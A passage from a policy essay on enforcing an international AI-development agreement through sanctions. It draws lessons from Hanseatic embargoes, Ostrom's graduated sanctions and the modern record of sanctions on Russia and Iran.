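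Simulations of this kind are good for checking whether an argument is consistent and finding the assumption it depends on. Galan and Izquierdo did both for Axelrod's metanorms, and the simulated races show that costly punishment isn't necessarily futile. But a figure such as 56 percent applies only within the model, and the simulations can't show whether a particular cabinet would accept a year of lost exports.

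### How merchants kept their embargoes

Medieval merchants faced this problem in foreign cities, where rulers might rob them or let others do it. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) asks how they could trade there safely. No court had authority over the rulers, so the merchants could punish them only by staying away.

If a city already had about as many merchants as it could use, the ruler hardly noticed when one stayed away. A boycott by many merchants hurt him more, but as trade dried up, each remaining merchant became more valuable to him, and he could offer special terms to anyone who came back. The offer was believable because he now badly needed the trade. An embargo that worked therefore increased the reward for breaking it. Greif and his co-authors concluded that merchants needed an organisation that could both announce an embargo and compel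 its own members to keep it.

The German Hanse, a league of trading towns, faced this problem in Bruges, then the main market in Flanders. German merchants moved their trade out of the city around 1280 and won back their privileges, but the abuses returned. The merchants' local organisation had no power over Germans outside Bruges who might come to take their place. When the Hanse imposed another embargo in 1358, it threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that disobeyed. Two years later Flanders settled on terms that suited the Hanse.

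Italian cities watched their merchants just as closely. In the 1340s a Genoese merchant fell ill in Central Asia and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz, a Persian city under a Genoese embargo. His father had to defend him before Genoa's trade officials, who acquitted him because he had carried no goods.

Rulers sometimes welcomed the guilds. A ruler who wanted more trade had to convince merchants that he would protect them, and his promise was more credible if they could punish him for breaking it. The same reasoning might appeal to a superpower that wanted others to trust its promises about AI. The United States or China could gain something from the other by making itself easier to punish, if it cared more about the agreement than about its freedom to leave.

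An AI coalition would face the same kind of offer that the rulers made. In the example with three suppliers, a supplier gains 1.8 by taking part if the others share its losses from retaliation. The violator has to bribe only one supplier, so an offer worth 2 is enough to end the embargo. If a desperate violator offers 10, the coalition has to threaten that supplier with a loss of more than 8.2. The states whose supplies are essential do not face the ordinary free-rider problem, but any one of them can end the embargo by taking a bribe. The violator would have little reason to bribe the seven states whose help was never essential.

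The Hanse could make a large threat against its members because a merchant it excluded lost his privileges in Bruges, London, Bergen and Novgorod. The European Union has a comparable hold over its members today. Its governments must agree on sanctions unanimously, but once they do, the rules bind companies in all 27 countries, and the Commission can take a government that ignores them to court. Both cases depend on some authority over members. The Hanse had no power over the ruler of Flanders, but it had a good deal over Lübeck's merchants. A coalition on AI would likewise need some authority over its own members before it could do much to a violator.

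That authority would be weakest where the coalition most needed it. The coalition's natural threat against a disloyal member is to withhold chips, but the members best placed to break an embargo are those that make the chips or the machines used to produce them. The Netherlands, for example, would have little reason to fear losing access to machines it makes itself. Its partners would still have some hold over it because it depends on other countries for parts of those machines, including mirrors from Germany and light sources from the United States, but the American parts would provide no leverage if the United States were the violator. Permanently expelling a supplier for selling to the violator would also be a poor punishment, because the coalition would lose the supplier and the violator would keep the goods.

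## Graduated sanctions: what Ostrom found and whether it carries over to states

Expulsion is the heaviest penalty a group can impose on a member, and groups that have governed themselves for centuries seldom start with it. In *Governing the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied villages and farming districts that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people from using them and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. In Ostrom's cases, from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines, the users wrote the rules, watched one another and punished cheats themselves. Many theorists had expected users to ruin such a resource unless a government took charge or it was divided into private property. States that signed an AI agreement without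 a central authority would be in roughly the same position as these users.

Ostrom found eight features that the long-lived arrangements had in common, and called them design principles:

- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- The rules fit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
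- The users watch one another, or guards who answer to the users do it for them.
- Users who break a rule face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
- Users and officials have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.
- Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups manage their own affairs inside bigger ones.

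Ostrom described the list as speculative, and she thought her cases proved that such arrangements were feasible, not that they were likely. In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), she noted that other communities had failed to prevent overuse.

### A few pennies for stealing water

The penalties in some of these places were very small. In fifteenth-century Castellón, near Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, farmers depended on canals patrolled by guards, and each farmer could irrigate when the water reached him in rotation. The historian Thomas Glick analysed the surviving books of fines, which cover 1443 and 1486. They record 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. Some 42 percent of the offences were attempts to get water illegally, and the others were acts that harmed somebody else, such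 as flooding a road or a fallow field.

The rules allowed high fines, but the fines actually charged were a few pennies at most. They varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once.

Ostrom estimated how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year, or 25,000 in total, and the books record about 200 thefts a year, a rate of 0.8 percent. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate was only about 3 percent.

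In the Japanese mountain villages that Margaret McKean studied, the penalties also started low but rose much further. The villages opened their common land only on set days, and most hired "detectives" to patrol it on horseback. Detectives could demand cash and sake from occasional offenders and keep both. The village confiscated the illegal harvest and made the offender pay to recover his tools and horse. Fines rose steeply for serious offences and for people who were slow to make amends. In the worst cases, the village shunned the offender completely or banished him.

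### Why a small first penalty can work

In Ostrom's explanation, most people were willing to obey the rules as long as they believed that most others did too, because nobody wanted to be the only one making a sacrifice. For these people, the first fine is mainly information. The offender learns that guards catch people who cheat, so his neighbours are probably keeping the rules. The neighbours hear about the fine and can draw the same conclusion. The offender also loses some of his reputation for reliability, and he can recover it only by keeping the rules.

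A heavier fine would add little to this and might do harm. The group needs to win back a farmer who steals water once because his crop is dying. If the fine ruins him, he may resent it and stop cooperating. The neighbour who imposes it might also be in the same trouble next summer and want leniency. Ostrom expected penalties to rise for someone who steals repeatedly, partly to stop others from following his example.

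Graduated sanctions contrast with the repeated game in which each state threatens to stop complying for good after the first breach. If thirty states have signed an AI agreement and each has an independent 5 percent chance each year of breaking some reporting rule by accident, the chance that none does so in the first year is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. An agreement that ended at the first breach would therefore probably not last a year, even if no member wanted to cheat. Ostrom observed that such threats were mathematically attractive, but that she had not read about or visited any community that used them.

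Her cases also suggest how people can come to punish others even when doing so is a burden. In the ten-state example, a state that joins the sanctions gives up 2 to gain 0.5. The communities she studied had made watching and punishing easier and had rewarded the people who did it. Where irrigators take turns, the next farmer is already at the canal waiting for his water, so he notices without extra effort if the farmer ahead of him runs late. In Castellón the accuser received a third of the fine, and the official who ran the canals took the rest. Finding an offender also brought status.

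The least obvious benefit of monitoring was information. A farmer who will keep the rules only while others do needs to know whether they are. If he checks and finds no cheating, he learns that it is safe to keep complying, although earlier theorists would have said he had wasted his time.

Some of these rewards have counterparts among states. The United States and China would watch each other's data centres anyway, as neighbouring irrigators watch each other's gates. A tariff on the violator's goods brings in revenue, although consumers in the country imposing it may pay much of it. Export controls are the measure most likely to slow a forbidden AI project, but they reward the enforcing country least, because they bring in no revenue and cost it sales.

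### What later studies found

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that had tested the principles directly or indirectly, and found the principles well supported. It proposed splitting three of the eight into two parts each, but not graduated sanctions, according to *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*, a post on the Resilience Alliance's website. The post also describes the reviewers as Ostrom's colleagues, so a sceptic might also want a review by someone less close to her. The larger limitation is that communities with graduated sanctions usually have several of the other features too, which makes it difficult in field studies to separate the effect of mild first penalties from the effect of, say, good guards.

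Models and experiments can separate them. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, simulated 100 players who meet in groups of four. Each player starts with 1 and can contribute 0.1 to a common goal. If fewer than three of the four contribute, everyone in the group risks losing all they have left. Some contributors also pay 0.03 into a fund that fines non-contributors 0.3. Players tend to copy those who do better.

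In the second version of the model, the fine depended on how many people in the group held back. With the paper's settings, a person who held back alone was fined about half as much as each person was when two or more held back. In the third version, payments into the fund also depended on how many people held back. Graduated fines alone produced more contributors but hardly any more people willing to support the fund. When both were graduated, supporting the fund cost little while nobody held back, so more people kept doing it. At low risk, these groups reached the goal more than three times as often as groups with fixed fines and payments.

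This is good evidence for matching penalties to harm, but much weaker evidence for starting with light ones. One person who holds back in a group of four does no damage, because the other three can still reach the goal. In the model, the fine is light in that case and heavier than the fixed fine when the group is about to fail. Since a single forbidden training run might endanger everyone, matching penalties to harm would mean a severe penalty for the first offence.

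The graduated payments are also harder to copy than the graduated fines. In the model, players who support the fund pay whatever it needs, but a government might refuse to pay more during a crisis. A deposit collected at signing would avoid that.

Other models reach different conclusions. Couto and colleagues report that Iwasa and Lee found in 2013 that fines which grow with the offence can produce the largest total benefit. The title of the 2013 paper adds the condition that people differ from one another, and the model left out the cost of punishing. The first assumption fits states, which differ from one another far more than villagers do, but the second does not, because punishing a superpower would be expensive.

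In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) found that graduated punishment worked better when players met at random, while strict punishment, in which anyone who falls below the punisher's standard receives the full penalty, worked better among fixed neighbours. There, a player who raised his standard pushed his neighbours to cooperate more, so standards and cooperation rose together. States deal with the same few partners for decades, which looks more like the fixed-neighbour case, although the major AI powers don't affect only the states next to them.

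Experiments with people have supported Ostrom's findings more strongly. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) had people share a resource in a laboratory and sanction one another. They compared strict penalties with penalties that depended on the offender's record, and groups that chose their own system with groups that were assigned one. The graduated penalties worked better in the long term, but there was only partial evidence that letting groups choose helped. Ostrom's explanation would predict an advantage in the long term, because reputations take time to build, but an AI agreement might face its decisive test in its first few years.

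Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) used a computer model to study when graduated sanctions arise. A planner who could only impose fines chose graduated ones only if the simulated users judged new situations by their resemblance to earlier ones. This fits the idea that people learn from a small fine. For that to work with states, a government that paid a small penalty for a late report would have to conclude that a hidden training run would also bring a penalty, but it might well treat the two as unrelated.

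Outside the laboratory, people may not punish worse violations more severely. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field* reports a field experiment in which people were no more likely to punish a worse violation, either by confronting the violator or by refusing to help him, although they feared retaliation more. Members of a coalition would fear retaliation even more, since the worst violation of an AI agreement would probably come from a state able to hurt all of them.

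### From villages to states

About a thousand households shared Castellón's water, and none could have defied all the others for long. At most a handful of states could do the training runs that an AI agreement forbids, and the strongest of them could seriously damage any country that fined it. Villages sometimes accommodated powerful rule-breakers too. A detective in the Japanese village of Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save the crop. As punishment, the village asked them for a donation to the school instead of the usual sake.

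Leaving was also much harder for a farmer than it would be for a superpower. Near Valencia, the right to water belonged to the land, so a farmer who left gave up both. The Japanese villages backed their small fines with the threat of banishment, which few households could have endured. An AI agreement would need an equally serious threat behind its small first penalty. Complete economic isolation would badly hurt the United States or China, but either could probably survive it, and so could refuse the small penalty too.

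Ostrom also thought that graduated penalties worked where the punishers knew a lot about the offender's circumstances and the harm that excessive punishment would do. Valencia's water court met every Thursday outside the cathedral and decided cases on the spot, with farmers looking on. The official whose own canal was in dispute took no part in the decision. In MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, the United States could vote on the case against itself. Diplomats know one another fairly well, but an inspectorate would struggle to tell whether an American or Chinese agency had hidden a training run on orders from the top or misunderstood a rule.

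For resources that belong to larger systems, Ostrom's answer was to organise in layers. Spanish irrigators had three or four levels of organisation, and she warned that rules at one level without rules at the others may not last. An AI agreement could do this by having national regulators penalise companies and an international body assess the regulators, as Trager and colleagues proposed. Only breaches by governments would then go to the coalition, so most small offences would not become disputes between superpowers. In a model by Couto and colleagues, many small institutions did better than one covering the whole population. But each group of four in the model had its own goal, and its failure did not ruin the others, whereas a secret AI project in one country would affect everyone, however well other regions governed themselves.

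Ostrom wrote that full compliance may be essential when one breach can do enormous harm and bring the offender an enormous gain. Her example was the Japanese village of Shiwa during a severe drought, when even the guards were tempted to break the dikes. All the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency ended, keeping one another in sight so that nobody could break a dike. The equivalent for AI would be constant monitoring of large data centres, with the power to shut one down, because a schedule of fines would come too late to prevent the harm.

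### A ladder for AI

The draft agreement for middle powers contains the most explicit ladder so far. It rises with the danger of the research that a state does outside the agreed system of checks:

1. The coalition tightens its export controls on the state.
2. It imposes targeted sanctions.
3. It imposes a broad embargo.
4. It isolates the state economically.

In extreme cases, members could also treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

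This differs from the villages' graduated sanctions in two ways. First, it responds to how dangerous the research is, whereas a Japanese village also considered the offender's record and his willingness to make amends. Second, even the mildest sanction is severe, because the coalition would already be denying AI hardware and software to every state outside it. A superpower that had never joined would therefore face nothing as mild as a fine of a few pennies.

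Graduated sanctions would also be lightest early on, when they would have the most effect. The coalition's penalties grow as a state gets closer to superintelligence, but so does what the state stands to gain. That is an argument for making the early penalties heavier, but the coalition would then have to accept heavy costs while the evidence of danger was still thin and its members were least sure of one another.

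Escalating sanctions slowly makes sense for lesser breaches within an agreement. A late declaration usually has a mundane explanation, and waiting a month does the other members almost no harm. The table lists a reasonable first response to each of four breaches. These pairings are illustrative and don't come from any treaty.

| Breach | Could it be innocent? | Cost of waiting | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
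| A chip register arrives late | Usually | Very small | Public notice, then a small fine |
| A data centre refuses to admit inspectors | Sometimes | Rises daily, as operators can move chips or wipe records | A deadline in days, then no new chips |
| A run goes slightly over the limit after several rounds of training | Sometimes | Moderate | Suspend the work and settle how to count the rounds |
| A hidden run goes far over the limit | Hardly ever | Possibly irreversible | Cut off chips and related services at once |

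Sanctions for refusing inspectors access should be graduated, but they should escalate quickly. The first refusal might come from a guard following old instructions. By the third, the coalition should assume that the government has something to hide, because otherwise refusing access would be the easiest way to conceal a forbidden training run.

Sanctions that escalate slowly don't suit a large hidden training run. In the earlier example, sanctions begin in month 12 of an 18-month project. If the coalition escalated one step every three months, it would reach the broad embargo in month 18, just as the project finished. A government that had spent months concealing tens of thousands of chips would also learn little from the small first penalty, because it already knew the rule and had accounted for the risk of getting caught.

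Even then, the coalition should probably keep something in reserve. If it imposes its full penalty for the first forbidden run, the violator has nothing more to lose by starting a second, larger one. The coalition would do better to immediately take steps that slow the project, such as cutting off chips, and threaten to restrict the remaining ordinary trade if the state continues. It should also say exactly what the state must do to get the chips back, because a penalty the violator can't end gives it no reason to stop.

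### Fixing the steps in advance

The middle-power draft would settle the penalties in advance. Doing so saves time in a crisis and lets a reluctant government tell its exporters that the treaty leaves it no choice.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a mechanism of this kind. If a party to the deal complained to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto would therefore bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China. But Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, six years before anyone succeeded in using the mechanism.

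An AI agreement could close that gap by having penalties follow the inspectors' finding on a set schedule unless members vote to stop them. That would put heavy pressure on the inspectors. It would also remove the discretion that Ostrom's communities regularly used. The officials in Castellón, for example, could have charged far more than a few pennies but chose not to. In one Japanese village, the forest survived the depression of the 1930s even though villagers who saw their neighbours cutting trees illegally kept quiet, because they knew people were desperate and expected the hardship to pass.

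Fixed steps also encourage governments to stop just short of them. If the embargo starts at 10^24 operations, a state can train as many models as it likes just under that number. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with the same amount of computing, so a threshold that marked danger when members signed may be far too high five years later.

A coalition could set a minimum response to large hidden runs and only a maximum for other violations. Officials could then be lenient about a late register, as they were in Castellón, but no government could bargain away the first response to a large hidden run. The members would still have to update the threshold for a large run regularly, and each update would give a state already close to it a chance to argue for a higher one.

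## The record of multilateral economic sanctions

An embargo that starts automatically is useful only if embargoes change what governments do. Researchers who have counted past cases put the success rate of sanctions between about one in three and one in twenty-three. Most of the gap comes from how they defined a sanction and a success.

### How researchers count success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 174 episodes between the First World War and 2000, which it counted as 204 cases because some had several targets or phases. It scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A case counted as a success if the result was 9 or more. If a sender got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions played only a minor part (2), the case scored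 8 and counted as a failure. If the sender got part of what it wanted (3) and sanctions made a modest contribution (3), the case counted as a success. By this rule, 70 of the 204 cases succeeded, or 34 percent.

The rate depended heavily on what the sender wanted. The last two columns give the target's average loss as a percentage of its national income, excluding the UN sanctions on Iraq after 1990, which did far more damage than any others.

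| Sender's goal | Cases | Success rate | Loss when sanctions succeeded | Loss when they failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 80 | 31% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Weakening military potential | 29 | 31% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% | 5.5 | 0.7 |
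| All | 204 | 34% | 3.3 | 1.6 |

In four of the five groups, successful sanctions hurt the target more than failed ones did. The earlier example of an 18-month AI project assumed a loss of 3 percent of GDP a year, which is about average for successful sanctions, and the violator still gained far more than it lost.

Sanctions against a forbidden AI project would be among the hard cases. They would resemble attempts to weaken a rival's military potential, which succeeded 31 percent of the time. But in seven of those nine successes the sender also used or threatened covert or military measures, and the group includes both world wars. Efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Hufbauer and colleagues judge that American pressure in the 1970s worked very well on South Korea and Taiwan, played a limited part in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, and failed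 in India and Pakistan. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence, so they stood to lose its protection as well as trade.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five of them. In 18 of the others, he thought force or the threat of it had decided the outcome. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear.

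Pape's count is a fair answer to the narrow question of whether sanctions work by themselves. He did not examine whether they make force more effective, so his figure is of little use for judging a coalition that keeps force in reserve. He also defined sanctions as attempts to change a government's mind by hurting its economy, and treated denying a rival particular goods to hold back its weapons as a different strategy. Hufbauer and colleagues likewise left out most cases in which the sender mainly wanted to keep dangerous goods out of someone's hands. Both counts therefore measure deterrence by punishment much better than deterrence by denial, and a chip embargo that stalled a training run without changing anybody's mind could count as a failure in either.

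*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) is newer and is the largest collection, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It scores each of the sender's declared goals separately, as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or still ongoing. Any single success rate therefore depends on how these scores are combined. EXEL Magazine reports that the database's creators found a range of 30 to 50 percent. Two of them, Syropoulos and Yotov (2023), write in *Reflections on the Impact of Economic Sanctions* that most sanctions miss their goals, though the success rate may be rising.

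Counting ongoing cases makes a large difference to the success rate, because governments seldom lift sanctions. If 30 of 100 sanctions had succeeded, 30 had failed and 40 were still running, the success rate would be 50 percent among finished cases but 30 percent overall. According to Yalcin and colleagues, the share of sanctions still running reached a record in recent years.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about applying this database to a treaty. As Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Economic Sanctions*, it leaves out retaliation authorised by the WTO, including cases like Brazil's cotton dispute, in which one member enforced an agreement against another. It also contains very few recent embargoes of the kind the middle-power draft puts near the top of its ladder. Complete trade sanctions have affected fewer than one in a thousand pairs of countries since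 2003, and about four in five sanctions regimes in 2023 did not restrict trade. Most of the recent record therefore concerns measures such as frozen bank accounts and travel bans.

In *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho studied UN measures since the Cold War against particular people, organisations and goods. They distinguished three purposes of sanctions: coercing a target into changing its behaviour, constraining it by making the behaviour harder, and signalling that it has broken a norm. They judged that the UN's sanctions coerced effectively in only about one episode in ten, but constrained or signalled effectively in more than a quarter. Constraint might be enough for an AI agreement, since slowing a forbidden project would make the other members safer even if the government behind it still rejected the rules.

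### Threats that never become sanctions

All these rates could mislead, because the most effective sanctions may be those that are threatened but never imposed. Suppose that senders threaten sanctions in 100 disputes. In 50, the target gives way at once, so the senders impose nothing. They carry out the other 50 threats, and ten of those targets give way later. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20 percent, although the senders got what they wanted in 60 of the 100 disputes.

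Only 11 of the 204 cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* were threats that the sender never carried out, and the Global Sanctions Data Base doesn't record threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* describes a dataset that includes threats. It also states that early research concentrated on prominent cases, which had become prominent because they had dragged on, as in the case of Cuba.

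Selection can also make sanctions look more effective than they are. Governments may not threaten a country that they expect to ignore them, so the disputes where sanctions are least likely to work never enter the data. This is probably most common in disputes with great powers.

Before anyone has cheated on an AI agreement, the success rate of threatened sanctions is the better guide, since a treaty that deterred every violation would leave no imposed sanctions to count. Once inspectors have found a large hidden training run, the threat has already failed, and the lower success rate of imposed sanctions is more relevant. But the government may have cheated because it expected to escape detection or doubted that the other parties would act together. If they do act together, it might reconsider.

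### Whether more senders help

There is surprisingly little evidence that sanctions work better when more countries impose them. Hufbauer and colleagues rated the cooperation that the main sanctioning country received from others on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.1 for both successful and failed sanctions. In the second edition of their study, more cooperation was associated with less success.

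Part of the explanation is that governments look for partners when the task is hard, and not for modest goals such as freeing one political prisoner. When the goal was to weaken military potential, successful cases had an average cooperation score of 2.9 and failures 2.4. For other major policy changes, the averages were 2.5 and 1.8. Partners seem to help in the cases that most resemble a violation of an AI agreement, though the samples are small.

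Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan (2002) gave a reason why adding countries to a sanctions coalition might also make success less likely. A coalition might want a violator to stop a training run, admit inspectors and release some jailed engineers, and its members might differ in how much they care about each demand. The violator can then satisfy one member by releasing the engineers, and keep training. If the coalition makes a single demand, the violator has fewer such offers to make. An institution that decides for all the members also makes separate deals harder.

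Daniel Drezner (2000) tested bargaining problems of this sort against a simpler explanation, that coalitions form well enough and then decay. He found more support for decay. Governments that had promised to take part drifted back to trading with the target, because their own firms complained or because they hoped others would carry on without them. They were less likely to drift back when an international organisation backed the sanctions. These governments are second-order free-riders that join the sanctions and then quietly stop taking part.

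Navin Bapat and Morgan (2009) re-examined the question with the newer data, which covered many more disputes and included threats of sanctions. Contrary to the older result, sanctions with several senders succeeded more often than sanctions with one. The study also found some evidence that sanctions work better when they concern a single issue and when an international institution is involved.

The three studies disagree about how often coalitions succeed, but they mostly agree on what keeps coalitions together. An AI coalition would do better to demand one thing, such as the end of the training run, than to add complaints about trade or human rights. It would also need rules that keep members in when their enthusiasm fades. The European Union's broad economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all the member governments renew them, which has repeatedly given Hungary bargaining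 power. The UN's sanctions on Iraq, by contrast, continued until the Security Council voted to lift them, so the United States or Britain could keep them in place alone with its veto. Such a default keeps sanctions in law, but members can still stop enforcing them. Although the Iraq sanctions lasted until 2003, Hufbauer and colleagues observe that the coalition behind them was breaking up by 1999.

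### When other countries fill the gap

Even if every member stays in the coalition, other countries can sell the target what it has lost. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes two kinds of such sanctions busting. Some governments help the target for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did when it subsidised Cuba. In other countries, private firms trade with the target because it will now pay more.

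Trade that undermines sanctions often passes through allies of the country that imposed them. The United Arab Emirates depends on American protection, yet Dubai became one of the main routes for goods into Iran. A country imposing sanctions can be reluctant to punish an ally it needs for other reasons, and traders in the allied country know this.

The older figures support the view that outside help to targets matters. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues studied, 23 percent of the targets that held out had significant help from another power, against 11 percent of those that gave way. Cases with such help lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the others. Causation runs both ways, since a long dispute also gives a rival more time to offer help. Early and Cilizoglu warn in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that most research on sanctions relies on twentieth-century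 cases, and that governments now use sanctions very differently.

A sender can try to stop other countries' companies from trading with the target by threatening them with secondary sanctions. In 1981 and 1982 the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments refused to cooperate, and the quarrel within the alliance ruined the sanctions. Britain and several other countries have passed laws to protect their companies from such demands. Hufbauer and colleagues concluded that pressure on third parties seldom works, though it has had more mixed results in the later sanctions on Russia and Iran.

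### Russia since 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States, the European Union and several allies froze the assets of Russian officials and companies, barred the largest state banks from long-term loans, and stopped selling Russia arms and some equipment for oil production. The other members of the G8 also suspended Russia from the group. Russia kept Crimea, and in February 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

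The second round was far heavier. The coalition froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and banned exports of advanced technology. The EU stopped buying most Russian oil. The G7 countries barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian oil sold above a set price. Yalcin and colleagues call this the most comprehensive sanctions regime ever imposed on a major economy. The coalition produced more than half of the world's output, and Russia about 2 percent.

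The economic damage was smaller than most people expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by a little over 1 percent, then grew for the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. Using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the barriers between them, Yalcin and colleagues estimated that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24 percent relative to its trade with countries that had not joined. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effect, and British and Japanese ones the smallest.

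Trade cuts also varied widely within the EU, although its sanctions bind all members. Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland cut trade most, while Malta, Estonia and Latvia were among those that cut it least. Estonia and Latvia are hardly friendly to Russia, so political will can't be the whole explanation. Firms in a small neighbouring country may find it harder to replace their Russian business, or easier to continue it through third parties. An AI coalition could see similar differences, because a common legal text can leave much of the enforcement to national customs offices and companies.

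Russia also redirected its trade, selling oil to India and China and buying Western goods through Turkey and Central Asia. Any sanction changes prices and so reroutes some trade, but Yalcin and colleagues found that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than their model predicted from price changes alone. This implies that trading directly with those countries had become cheaper, for instance through new payment channels and shipping routes. They think the savings could be large enough to offset the coalition's sanctions and even leave Russia better off.

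That last possibility deserves some scepticism. The estimate rests on two years of wartime trade data, which the paper says to treat cautiously. It also covers trade as a whole, and a country can replace lost oil customers much more easily than an advanced machine that only one company makes. But the estimate shows that a coalition with more than half of the world's output left plenty of room for other countries to trade with the target.

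In December 2023 the United States began threatening foreign banks with secondary sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's military industry, and banks in China and Turkey became slower to process Russian business. In October 2025 it sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil.

The United States then eased its sanctions on Russian oil. Early in 2026, Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil trade, according to *Sanctions Update* (2026) from the American law firm Steptoe. In May, Washington extended a licence for certain petroleum of Russian origin until 17 June, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The oil shortage caused by the closure was probably the main reason. Russia had made no concession that would explain the extension, and four years of sanctions had not persuaded it to withdraw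 from Ukraine. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 2022 scholars agreed almost universally that the sanctions would do serious economic harm but would not make Russia leave.

### Iran before and after the 2015 deal

Supporters of sanctions cite the case of Iran most often. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the Obama-era financial sanctions as a success that made American officials more confident in the method.

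The Security Council passed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, aimed mainly at Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. More damaging measures came in 2012, when a new American law threatened to cut foreign banks off from the US financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Banks were exempt if their country significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil, and Japan, South Korea, India, Turkey and China obtained exemptions. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Within about a year, Iran's oil exports had fallen by roughly half and its currency had lost more than half of its value.

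These secondary sanctions succeeded where those over the Soviet pipeline had failed. Europe supported them this time, other producers could supply the missing oil, and each buyer could qualify for an exemption with a reduction it could manage. The threat of losing access to dollars was also unusually strong, because a large bank can hardly operate without them. A coalition without the United States would have no comparable threat, and if the United States were the violator, it could use the dollar against the coalition.

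When UN sanctions began in 2006, Iran was running only a few hundred centrifuges, and the Security Council had demanded that it suspend enrichment. Iran signed an interim agreement in November 2013 and the full deal in July 2015. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium, but the deal allowed it to continue enriching at a low level. The sanctions took nine years to produce this compromise, and the programme grew enormously in the meantime. The compromise was an achievement for a technology that develops slowly, but sanctions that took this long would have been useless against a project that needed 18 months.

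After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored its sanctions alone in 2018, Iran's oil exports fell further than they had under the earlier multilateral sanctions, then recovered as Chinese refiners bought the oil at a discount. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. American pressure did serious economic harm both times, but Iran, which in 2015 could expect that complying would end the pressure, had good reason to doubt this after 2018.

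### The snapback and the quarrel over it

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a veto-proof mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, usually called the snapback. When Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted.

Russia, China and Iran said that the procedure was void. They argued that the three European countries had lost the right to invoke it by breaking the deal themselves, because they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and had kept sanctions that should have ended in 2023. They also said that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute process. The Europeans replied that they had started that process in January 2020, and that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than forty times the deal's limit.

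In 2020 the United States had already tried to trigger the snapback, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Almost all the other Council members rejected this argument, and the attempt failed. The European case was much stronger because all three states had stayed in the deal. But it is still unclear after both episodes when a state that has not fully met its own commitments may accuse another of breaking theirs.

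The snapback formally avoided the veto, but each government still decided whether to obey. *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues*, by the human-rights group REDRESS, notes that Britain and Canada reimposed sanctions on people linked to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Russia said it was not bound, as did China, which buys most of Iran's oil. Both can also obstruct the UN committee that oversees such sanctions, because it works by consensus.

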